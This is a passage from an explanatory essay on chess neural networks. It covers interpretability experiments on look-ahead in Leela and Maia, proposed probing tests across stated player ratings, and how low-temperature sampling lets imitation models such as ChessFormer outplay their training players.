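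Leela's policy learns to match how often a search visits each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the failed puzzles, an average of 93.1% of the visits went to the right move, so the training objective doesn't explain the failures. The network seems to have learned that safe moves are usually better, and to favour them even in positions where they are wrong. Lin and colleagues describe a similar case in the newer network, which gave a mate in one only 28.8%, behind a pawn capture with 35.8%. They traced this to the network giving too much weight to the defence of White's pawn on g2, though their detailed study covered only one position.

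### What Leela can tell us about imitating weak players

These findings make it more credible that the different-choice account applies to calculation as well as to the simple facts that Jiao and colleagues probed in Maia-2. A network can work out a winning line, represent the line's third move, pass that information back to the first move, and still rank a different first move higher.

But Leela is not trained to imitate weak players. Its training rewards finding the winning line in every position, which encourages calculation even when a later preference spoils the result. When the stated rating is 800, Maia-3's training rewards predicting the blunder. Maia-3 could learn to do this by calculating the winning line and dropping it near the end, as Leela does by mistake. It could equally learn not to calculate the line at low ratings, because players rated 800 almost never play it. The Leela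 results show that a transformer can do the first, but they don't show which one Maia-3 learned.

The 8,648 puzzles are also a selected sample, since they include only those where the solution had already appeared in a middle layer. For weak play, it would be more useful to know what share of all the correct moves Maia-3 misses at a rating of 800 are ranked first by its middle layers. Nobody has published that figure.

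### A look-ahead test across ratings

No published study appears to have tested Maia-2, Maia-3, Allie or Chess-GPT for look-ahead at several ratings. Jiao and colleagues leave plans of several moves to future work. Litman compared puzzles of different lengths in Maia-3 and found that the important heads were no deeper for longer lines. Litman did not probe for later moves or patch their squares.

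Maia-3 would be the best network to test. It has a vector for every square, it can use the rating from the first layer onward, and Litman's study came with an open-source tool, chessformer_lens, for examining its layers and heads. Maia-2 has no vectors for individual squares because its tokens are features of the whole board. Allie and Chess-GPT receive a game record, so a researcher who wanted to put a piece on a particular square would have to construct a different game that led to that position. Researchers could still probe Maia-2, Allie and Chess-GPT for later moves, but patching would need a new design.

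Researchers should first find out whether Maia-3 looks ahead at all. It is smaller than Leela's network and was trained on human moves instead of search results, so it may have learned less about later moves. If third-move probes and patching find no look-ahead at a stated rating of 2500, there is none that could weaken at lower ratings.

If the researchers do find it, the main test would take puzzles that Maia-3 solves at a rating of 2500 and run each one at every hundred points down to 700, with the same weights and no move history. Puzzles like the knight sacrifice, in which the opponent has only one legal reply, would be best because the researchers could lower both players' ratings together, as Jiao and colleagues did, without changing the reply that the network has to predict.

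Maia-3 will solve some of these puzzles at every rating, and those puzzles show whether look-ahead fades even when the chosen move stays the same. In others, its first choice will switch to a worse move at some rating, and these contain the mistakes that the two accounts are meant to explain. The researchers should report the two sets separately.

Researchers would train a probe at each rating to predict the third move's destination. They would also apply the probe trained at 2500 unchanged at the other ratings, as Jiao and colleagues did with their concept probes. Jenner and colleagues gave their probe the first move's destination, which they took from Leela's output. At 800, Maia-3 might output a different first move, so the probe should receive the correct destination, g6 in the example, at every rating.

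Patching would take two forms. The first would copy the vector for h4 from a run on the altered board at the same rating, as in the Leela experiments. The second would keep the board the same and copy the vector for h4 from the run at 2500 into the run at 800. The table gives the results each account predicts at a low rating for puzzles where the first choice has switched.

| Test at a low rating | Less-computation account | Different-choice account |
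|---|---|---|
| Probe for the third move | Accuracy falls towards that of the baselines | Accuracy stays about level |
| Patch h4 from the altered board | Little effect on g6 or on the output | The vector for g6 changes in later layers much as it does at 2500, even if the output barely moves |
| Copy h4 from the run at 2500 | Logit of the knight move rises | Little change, because the information was already there |

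The mixed view predicts that third-move probes stay fairly accurate while fifth-move probes get worse. The last test in the table could also miss a real loss of computation. If the head that connects h4 to g6 is less active at a rating of 800, putting the right information on h4 won't help, so researchers should also try copying that head's output.

A separate set of positions should cover threats by the opponent, like the one on f7. In that position, researchers could measure the logit of the blunder, the knight move to f6, before and after patching in the f7 activations from a board with White's bishop back on f1, where the threat doesn't exist. If the logit rises at 2500, information about the threat was lowering it. If it rises by a similar amount at 800, the network was using the threat at that rating too, and still predicted the blunder.

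### Small gaps, baselines and the beginner's own plan

At a low rating, the right move may have so little probability that patching can hardly lower it. Log odds help, because a fall from 2% to 1% is a large change on that scale, but they don't solve the problem. Copying every square from the altered board would reproduce that board's output, so the effect of copying any one square is usually no larger than the difference between the two boards' outputs.

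Suppose that at a rating of 2500 the right move has a probability of 60% on the original board and 1% on the altered one. The gap in log odds is about 5.0. If the probabilities at 800 are 3% and 1%, the gap is only about 1.1, and an effect as large as Leela's average of 1.88 is practically impossible. Sandmann and colleagues give a similar reason for the somewhat smaller effects in the puzzles that Leela fails. Researchers could report each effect as a share of the gap and leave out puzzles where the gap is tiny. The probes do not have this limitation, which is a good reason to run them as well.

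Removing heads can also give misleading results. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two ways of removing a head on a simple copying task. A common shortcut, which acts after the network has mixed the heads' outputs, gave results almost uncorrelated with those of the correct method, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The paper also calls for comparison heads and for data not used to choose the head. Researchers studying Maia-3 should therefore use half of the puzzles to find the head that links the third move to the first, and the other half to test it. They should repeat the search at 800, because a different head might link the moves at that rating.

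Probe accuracy on an untrained network varies between groups of puzzles, so each group needs its own untrained baseline. Cruz found that this baseline accuracy was notably higher for the first and second moves than for later ones. An untrained network may still not be a strict enough comparison, because the third move is sometimes easy to guess from the board. If a rook has only one open file to go to, a probe could predict the square without any look-ahead by the network. A second baseline should receive only the board and the correct first move.

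This second baseline is the same at every rating, so it cannot produce a false drop, but it indicates how large a real drop could be. If the baseline reaches 60% and the probe on Maia-3 reaches 75% at 2500, losing look-ahead completely would lower the probe's accuracy by only about 15 points.

The hardest problem is that a weak player may also have a plan, while all of these probes test only for the correct line. Suppose a player rated 800 would move the rook at once instead of the knight, hoping to capture a pawn with the rook next. A network that imitated this player's thinking would represent the pawn capture. The probe for h4 would fail, and researchers might conclude that the network had stopped looking ahead when it was following a worse line.

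To check for this, they could train another set of probes on the moves that players rated 800 actually made in positions from their games. Accuracy would be lower than for puzzles even if look-ahead were perfect, because beginners' moves are less predictable. To estimate the highest accuracy to expect at each rating, they could run Maia-3 at that rating on the board after the first two moves and measure how often its first choice matches the third. If the probes came close to this ceiling at both 800 and 2500, while those for the correct line failed at 800, neither account would be quite right. The network would be looking equally far ahead for both players, but along the line each would follow.

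## Low-temperature play that beats the players imitated

A chess network's strength depends on both its policy and the rule for picking a move from that policy. A program can sample moves in proportion to their probabilities, always take the most probable move, or do something in between. Changing this rule alone can raise a network's rating by hundreds of points.

The best evidence comes from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) in *Transcendence*. This group, which is separate from the Zhang and colleagues who built Allie, trained versions of a network called ChessFormer only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. When the networks nearly always played their most likely move, the 1000 and 1300 versions reached ratings of roughly 1450 to 1500, while the 1500 version did not surpass its players. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1450 scores about 93% against one rated 1000. The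 researchers call it transcendence when a model trained to imitate players performs better than the best of them.

### What temperature does to a policy

The setting that controls the choice of move is called temperature, written τ. The program raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability of move i = p_i^(1/τ) / Σ_j p_j^(1/τ)

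Dividing every logit by τ has the same effect. A temperature of 1 leaves the policy unchanged, and lower values concentrate it on the most likely moves. Near zero, the program always plays the most likely move, which is called greedy play.

Suppose that in some position every player in the training data plays the good move 40% of the time and each of three blunders 20% of the time. A network that imitates them perfectly assigns the same probabilities to these moves.

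| Temperature | Good move | Each blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 35% | 22% |
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 14% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.1% |

At a temperature near zero, the network always plays the good move in a position where every player it learned from blunders 60% of the time, even though it has learned nothing new about the position.

The formula in Zhang and colleagues' paper divides the probabilities, rather than the logits, by τ before applying softmax. Taken literally, it would give the good move a probability of only 29% at a temperature of 1 if those four moves were the only legal ones. Both formulas approach greedy play as τ approaches zero, so the difference does not affect the paper's proofs about low temperatures.

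### Averages and votes

The theory starts with k players, each with a policy f_i, who are equally likely to have supplied the move in any training position. With unlimited data, the network that best fits their moves learns the average of their policies:

f̄(move | position) = (1/k) Σ f_i(move | position)

If each move in each position has some reward, such as a probability of winning, the average policy's reward is the average of the players' rewards. That average cannot exceed the best player's reward, so at a temperature of 1 the network cannot beat the best player.

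Low temperature removes this limit. Zhang and colleagues prove that transcendence occurs at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if greedy play earns more than the best player. They describe greedy play as a majority vote among the players, but the winning move needs only the most votes, not a majority, as with the good move that gets 40% in the example.

They also prove that greedy play beats the players in two simple cases. In the first, a single player knows the best move but sometimes moves at random. In the second, each player is perfect in some positions and moves at random in all others. The random moves are spread evenly over the legal moves, so the best move is the most common even if only one player knows it.

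A vote can also help when every player's most frequent move is a blunder. Suppose two players each play the good move 45% of the time, and each plays a different blunder the other 55%. Greedy imitation of either player would blunder every time. Averaging their move probabilities gives the good move 45% and each blunder 27.5%, so greedy imitation of the average always plays the good move.

But voting makes things worse when most players share a mistake. In the opening trap, if 60% of players rated 800 move the knight, a network that imitates them at a temperature near zero always moves the knight and gets mated. Low temperature improves play overall only if it prevents more damage from scattered errors than it adds by repeating common ones.

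The theory fits real chess only loosely. The limit on the average policy applies to rewards over a fixed set of positions, and a game is a chain of positions in which one failure can lose everything. If one player always survives the opening and always loses the endgame, and another does the reverse, both lose every game. A network that copied one or the other at random in each phase would survive both phases a quarter of the time, even at a temperature of 1. (It would lose this advantage if it worked out from the opening which player it was imitating.)

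The theory also assumes that every player has a policy for every position, but after about move 15 nearly every game is unique. The network therefore has to estimate how such players would vote in a position none of them has seen. The quality of that vote depends on what the network represents about the position, so sampling explains only part of ChessFormer's strength.

### How the ChessFormer experiment worked

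Each ChessFormer has 50 million weights and was trained on Lichess games from January to October 2023. Like Chess-GPT, it receives only the text of the game so far. Zhang and colleagues had it play at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5 against Stockfish levels 1, 3 and 5, with 100 games against each level. They had already rated these levels at 1552, 1842 and 2142 by playing them against the Maia bots on Lichess. ChessFormer passed its rating cap only at low temperatures.

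The ratings are somewhat uncertain because the three Stockfish ratings have margins of error of 45 to 59 points and depend on the Maia bots' own ratings. An error of that size could not erase the 1000 version's lead of about 450 points, but it could change whether the 1500 version falls just short of its cap or just passes it.

The network chooses one character at a time, which complicates the idea of a vote on moves. In the 40% example, suppose the good move is a pawn move and the three blunders are all knight moves. The letter N, which begins every knight move, then has a probability of 60%. A program that always takes the most likely character would start with N and play a blunder, even though the pawn move is the most likely move. Choosing the most likely whole move might therefore make ChessFormer even stronger.

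### Where the extra strength comes from

To find out how lower temperatures help, Zhang and colleagues recorded 100 games between the 1000 version, at a temperature of 0.001, and Stockfish level 1. For each move the network played, they sampled 100 alternatives from the same position at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to compare the chances of winning after each.

| Measure | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.75 | Temperature 0.001 |
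|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of winning | 37.8% | 38.8% | 40.0% |
| Move is Stockfish's first choice | 22.6% | 25.1% | 29.6% |
| Move is in Stockfish's top three | 44.0% | 47.8% | 54.3% |
| Move is in Stockfish's top five | 56.3% | 60.4% | 66.9% |

Greedy play gained an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, which adds up over a game of about 38 moves. In some positions the gain was more than five points, and the researchers conclude that large improvements in relatively few positions produce most of the advantage. They do not report what share of positions accounts for most of the gain.

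In one of their examples, a queen can capture a bishop or a rook, but either capture loses the queen on the next turn. As the temperature falls, the network settles on taking a pawn with check instead. A vote should help in positions like this because players who overlook the danger split their votes between the two captures.

The greedy network still picks a different move from Stockfish's first choice about 70% of the time. It plays like a better amateur who makes fewer blunders, and its average chance of winning against Stockfish level 1 is below 50%.

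### Could illegal moves explain the gain?

ChessFormer can output illegal moves, and low temperatures probably make them rarer. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, an adversary induced illegal moves more often when chess networks sampled from their four most likely options than when they always chose the most likely one. A network that forfeits fewer games through illegal moves would gain rating points even if it chose no better among the legal ones.

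This explanation is unlikely because the ChessFormer matches' rule on illegal moves favours high temperatures. The network lost on an illegal move only after five failed attempts. At a temperature of 1, each attempt is sampled separately, so even if a fifth of all sampled moves were illegal, all five attempts would fail only about once in 3,000 turns. At 0.001, the five attempts are almost always identical, so an illegal first choice usually loses the game.

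The rise in agreement with Stockfish, from 22.6% at a temperature of 1 to 29.6% at low temperature, also suggests that low temperature does more than remove illegal moves. If that were its only effect, about 24% of the moves sampled at a temperature of 1 would have to be illegal. Chess-GPT, a network of the same size that takes the same kind of game record as input, makes legal moves 99.8% of the time.

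In a newer experiment, *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) matched a 210-million-weight transformer against the 1500 version of ChessFormer, with each playing its most likely legal move. ChessFormer won 7 games, drew 30 and lost 163, which puts it 363 rating points behind. Badanin's network was rated 1837 on Stockfish's scale, so ChessFormer's rating would be about 1475. That scale differs from Lichess's, but the result gives no sign that illegal moves kept this version from surpassing the players it imitated.

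### Why the gain disappears for stronger players

Zhang and colleagues think that the 1500 version failed because its training games were less varied. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that players rated 1500 and 2000 don't differ in this way. A vote can cancel only the errors that differ between players, so it cannot supply an idea that most of them lack.

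They measured variety by the normalised entropy of the moves that people played in a position:

normalised entropy = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i / log₂ N

Here p_i is the share of players who chose move i, and N is the number of legal moves. The value is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. With 30 legal moves, the 40% example has a value of about 0.39. Average entropy was highest in the games capped at 1000 and lowest in those capped at 1500, as the explanation predicts, but the measure covers only about 3,000 positions per cap, each with more than 100 recorded moves. Most middlegame positions occur only once and cannot be included, and stronger players may simply agree more about openings.

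Badanin's other matches are evidence against another possible explanation, that the network's size limits its strength to about 1500 whatever the training data. The same 210-million-weight network was only 166 points ahead of Chess-GPT, which suggests that Chess-GPT is about 200 points stronger than the 1500 version of ChessFormer. Chess-GPT and that version are the same size, but Chess-GPT's training games had no rating cap. Their training differed in other ways too, so this comparison cannot prove that variety is the cause.

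Greedy imitation of very strong players falls far short of their strength. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Masters*, fine-tuned Chess-GPT on the games of individual grandmasters, whose ratings averaged 2817. Playing greedily, the resulting networks scored close to 0.6 points per game against Stockfish's weakest level. Badanin fine-tuned a larger network on the online games of 14 top players, and the resulting networks played at 1850 to 1910 on Stockfish's scale. Masters already make few careless errors, so a vote over their moves removes few, and these networks evidently cannot reproduce much of the calculation behind the masters' moves.

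Nobody appears to have repeated the full temperature experiment in chess. Badanin tested only the version that did not outperform the players it imitated, and Frisoni and colleagues used the ChessFormer networks as starting points for further training.

### Do the original Maia bots outplay their training data?

Years before the ChessFormer experiment, Maia's developers, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, described a similar effect in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*. They wrote that each of the nine Maia networks plays above the ratings it was trained on. They compared playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, who tend to average out their individual mistakes.

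The public bots' Lichess ratings support this only at the bottom of the scale. The 1100 bot learned from players rated 1100–1199, according to Maia Chess' *maia v1*, but in May 2024 it was rated 1432 in blitz, 1513 in rapid and 1582 in classical. In June 2024, the 1500 bot was rated 1662 in rapid, a modest gain. The 1900 bot was rated only 1644 in blitz, about 250 points below its band, and was still at 1686 in April 2026.

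Bot ratings may be misleading, because people choose which bots to play and can learn to exploit one that repeats itself. In the Allie study, where Maia played each human opponent with the network nearest to their rating, Zhang and colleagues measured its performance at 1251 against players rated around 1100. It was roughly even with stronger players, up to 2100. The 1100 network therefore seems to outplay the players it was trained on by both measures, though by how much is uncertain, and there is no good evidence that the 1900 network does. The pattern resembles ChessFormer's, but neither set of results compares temperatures, so the resemblance does not establish that voting is the cause.

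Maia reproduces common mistakes, as the theory predicts. Anderson and colleagues report that even when a human makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact move more than 25% of the time.

### Denoising, selection and generalization

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can surpass the people it imitates. Voting is one, which the paper calls skill denoising. In skill selection, the model learns each topic mainly from those who know it. In skill generalization, it combines knowledge from several people to answer a question that none of them could.

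They tested all three with language models and a made-up world of about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts. Simulated experts wrote short paragraphs about this world that included their own false beliefs, and a model trained on those paragraphs had to complete true facts.

In the denoising setting, each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and made random errors about the rest. With 100 experts who were each right about 20% of the facts, a model that always gave its most likely answer was right more than 80% of the time. At a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

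Selection can work even without a low temperature. The earlier proof that an average cannot beat the best player assumed that everyone contributes equally in every position. If the people who know a topic write more about it, the average itself leans towards the right answer. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that transcendence at a temperature of 1 requires

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

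where r is an expert's reward on an input, g is the probability that the expert supplied that input's training example, and E is the average over test inputs. In other words, the better expert on an input must tend to be the one who supplies more of its examples. In the experiments, experts who each knew just 1% or 10% of the facts could together train a nearly perfect model, provided there were enough of them and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

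Something similar probably happens in chess openings. Players who often reach a particular opening have likely studied it, so the training data may contain sound moves for that opening that the average player would not find. ChessFormer might benefit from this at every temperature.

To generalize, the model had to combine two facts when no single expert knew both. For example, one expert might know who wrote a film's screenplay and another which award that writer received, and the question would ask which award the film's screenwriter won. A one-billion-parameter language model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a baseline based on simple statistical shortcuts. More varied wording in the training paragraphs raised the model's score to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate name, such as the screenwriter's, raised it to more than 60%, but the researchers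 classify this as selection because some expert knows each step.

Generalization is the only one of these mechanisms that would require the network to work out something none of the players could. The ChessFormer results can be explained without it. Zhang and colleagues themselves write that the removal of errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

### Strength without a change in planning

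The program applies the temperature after ChessFormer computes its logits, so for the same game record every activation is identical at temperatures of 0.001 and 1. Probes, ablations and patches would therefore give the same results at both. Yet at 0.001 the 1000 version plays at a rating of about 1450, while at 1 it plays no better than the players it imitates. Someone who saw only the game results might wrongly conclude that the model looks further ahead at low temperatures.

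Over a whole game, a lower temperature may also improve play indirectly. Greedy play leaves a record with fewer blunders, and a network that estimates skill from the moves so far, as Chess-GPT does, may then predict stronger moves. Some of ChessFormer's gain in rating could come from this feedback, which changes its activations. The comparison of individual moves excludes the feedback because it draws the alternatives from the same game record, and the moves were still better at the lower temperature. An experiment on Maia-2, which receives the current board but not the earlier moves, would exclude the feedback for whole games too.

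In the Allie study, Zhang and colleagues tested one version that was given its opponent's rating and sampled at a temperature of 1, and another that was always given a rating of 2500 and played greedily. Against opponents rated around 1100, the first performed at 1134 and the second at 1799. Both the rating and the temperature differed, so this comparison can't show how much of the 665-point gap came from each. Against opponents rated around 2500, both versions were given about the same rating, and greedy play performed at 2260 compared with 2136 for sampling. That difference of about 125 points is a better estimate of the effect of temperature alone at that level. Illegal moves could hardly explain this difference, since Allie gives them only 0.2% of the probability.

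Researchers who compare a network's play at different stated ratings therefore need to keep the temperature fixed. Jiao and colleagues do this by taking Maia-2's top-ranked move at every rating, so the blunders they count cannot come from unlucky sampling.

However, looking only at the top move hides other differences. *Otter* (2026), which introduces a chess network that also uses the clock and the move history, reports that such models systematically predict too few blunders. It attributes this to training, in which blunders are rare and receive little weight. But taking only the top move is enough to produce the effect. If 20% of players make a certain blunder, a perfect predictor gives it a probability of 20%, so it will seldom rank first.

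A low stated rating could also work like a high temperature inside the network. If Maia-3 halved all its logits when the rating fell from 2200 to 800, it would rank the moves in the same order, but moves sampled from its policy would be weaker. The rating must do more than this in Maia-2, because changing it can change which move ranks first, which temperature never does.

To separate the two effects, researchers could find, for each position, the temperature that brings the policy at 2200 closest to the policy at 800. Any remaining difference would reflect changes in the network's relative preferences among the moves. A high fitted temperature would mean that the policy is flatter at 800, which might be because the network computes less about the position or only because beginners' moves vary more. Researchers would have to probe the network at both ratings to tell which.
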